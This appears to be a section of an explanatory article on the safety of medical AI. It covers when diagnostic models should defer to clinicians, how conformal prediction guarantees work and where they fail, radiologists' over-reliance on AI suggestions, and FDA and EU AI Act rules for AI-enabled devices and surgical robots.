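In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues used past mammograms and chest X-rays to test a system that learns when an AI model should defer to a clinician. The system compared the model's confidence scores with clinicians' opinions and the eventual diagnoses to find the range of scores at which the clinicians were more reliable. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, compared with the usual process of two readers and an arbitrator. This is encouraging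 for routine screening, but the system learned when to defer from records of similar patients, so the result doesn't show that it would defer at the right time for a kind of patient absent from those records.

Deferral may also make clinicians worse at the cases they receive. Toma and Yusupov warn that if machines take the easy cases, doctors will see only the hardest ones and may lose skills they used to maintain through routine work. Their article is an opinion piece, so the concern is plausible but unmeasured.

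A surgical robot needs to recognise unusual anatomy before it places the first clip. If it stops halfway through cutting an artery, the surgeon has a bleeding patient and little time to work out what has happened. Timing matters less in diagnosis, because a scan is unchanged if a model declines to read it.

### A guarantee that depends on familiar patients

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee about a model's uncertainty. The model gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of one, and under a single assumption the list will contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, the method could work like this:

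1. Run the trained model on 99 new patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed.
2. Score each patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis, so that a high score means a poor prediction.
3. Put the scores in order and take the 90th lowest as the threshold.
4. For the next patient, list every diagnosis that would score no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 20%. For a patient with a 55% probability of pneumonia, a 30% probability of a clot in the lungs and a low probability of anything else, the list would contain two diagnoses. A hospital could have a clinician take over whenever the list is long or empty.

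The guarantee works because the next patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is poor, although a poor model will usually give longer lists. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption holds if the next patient comes from the same source as the other 99, but not if a doctor consults the model about her because her anatomy is unusual.

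Even when the assumption holds, the 90% rate is an average across patients. The list could contain the right diagnosis for 91% of ordinary patients but only 41% of the unusual 2%, and the average would still be 90%. A hospital can set a separate threshold for unusual patients if it can recognise them and has enough confirmed cases. It needs at least nine confirmed cases for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee, and with so few the lists may be too long to be useful. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a rate for every individual patient and still, in general, give lists short enough to be useful.

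### When people stop checking

Many proposals rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, especially after a run of good ones. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

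| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Not every wrong rating would have harmed a patient, since some categories on the scale are close together. Still, the experiment shows that a qualified person in charge may not be an independent check.

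A surgeon supervising the robot with the 98% average would see about one failure in every 50 operations, and only half of those failures would involve unusual anatomy, so she would have little practice at recognising them. Hospitals could ask clinicians to record their own opinion before seeing the model's output, or include occasional cases with known errors to test whether clinicians are still checking it. Both measures take time, which reduces the saving that made the system attractive.

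### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices according to intended use and risk, and it often clears a device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, and consider how to monitor the device after its release. Separate results for each group would reveal some failures that averages hide, but only if the groups are defined by unusual anatomy as well as by age and sex.

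In 2024 Audrey Lee and colleagues used a five-level autonomy scale to classify the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They placed 86% at level one, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control, and 8% at level three, where it can plan and carry out part of a procedure under supervision. The scale comes from researchers and isn't a legal test. It measures how much a robot does without help, so a high level doesn't mean that the robot works well on unusual patients.

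The European Union's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. They must also design each system so that its supervisors can understand its capacities and limitations and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a law taking effect that month had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Medical devices must still comply with existing device law in the meantime.

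None of these requirements directly tests whether a model understands anatomy or disease. They mostly require evidence that a device performs well enough for its intended use, which is close to what London recommended. Regulators could ask for more without defining understanding. For a gallbladder robot, they could require separate results for switched tubes, branched arteries and incomplete dissection, along with evidence that the robot stops before placing the first clip when it can't identify the duct.
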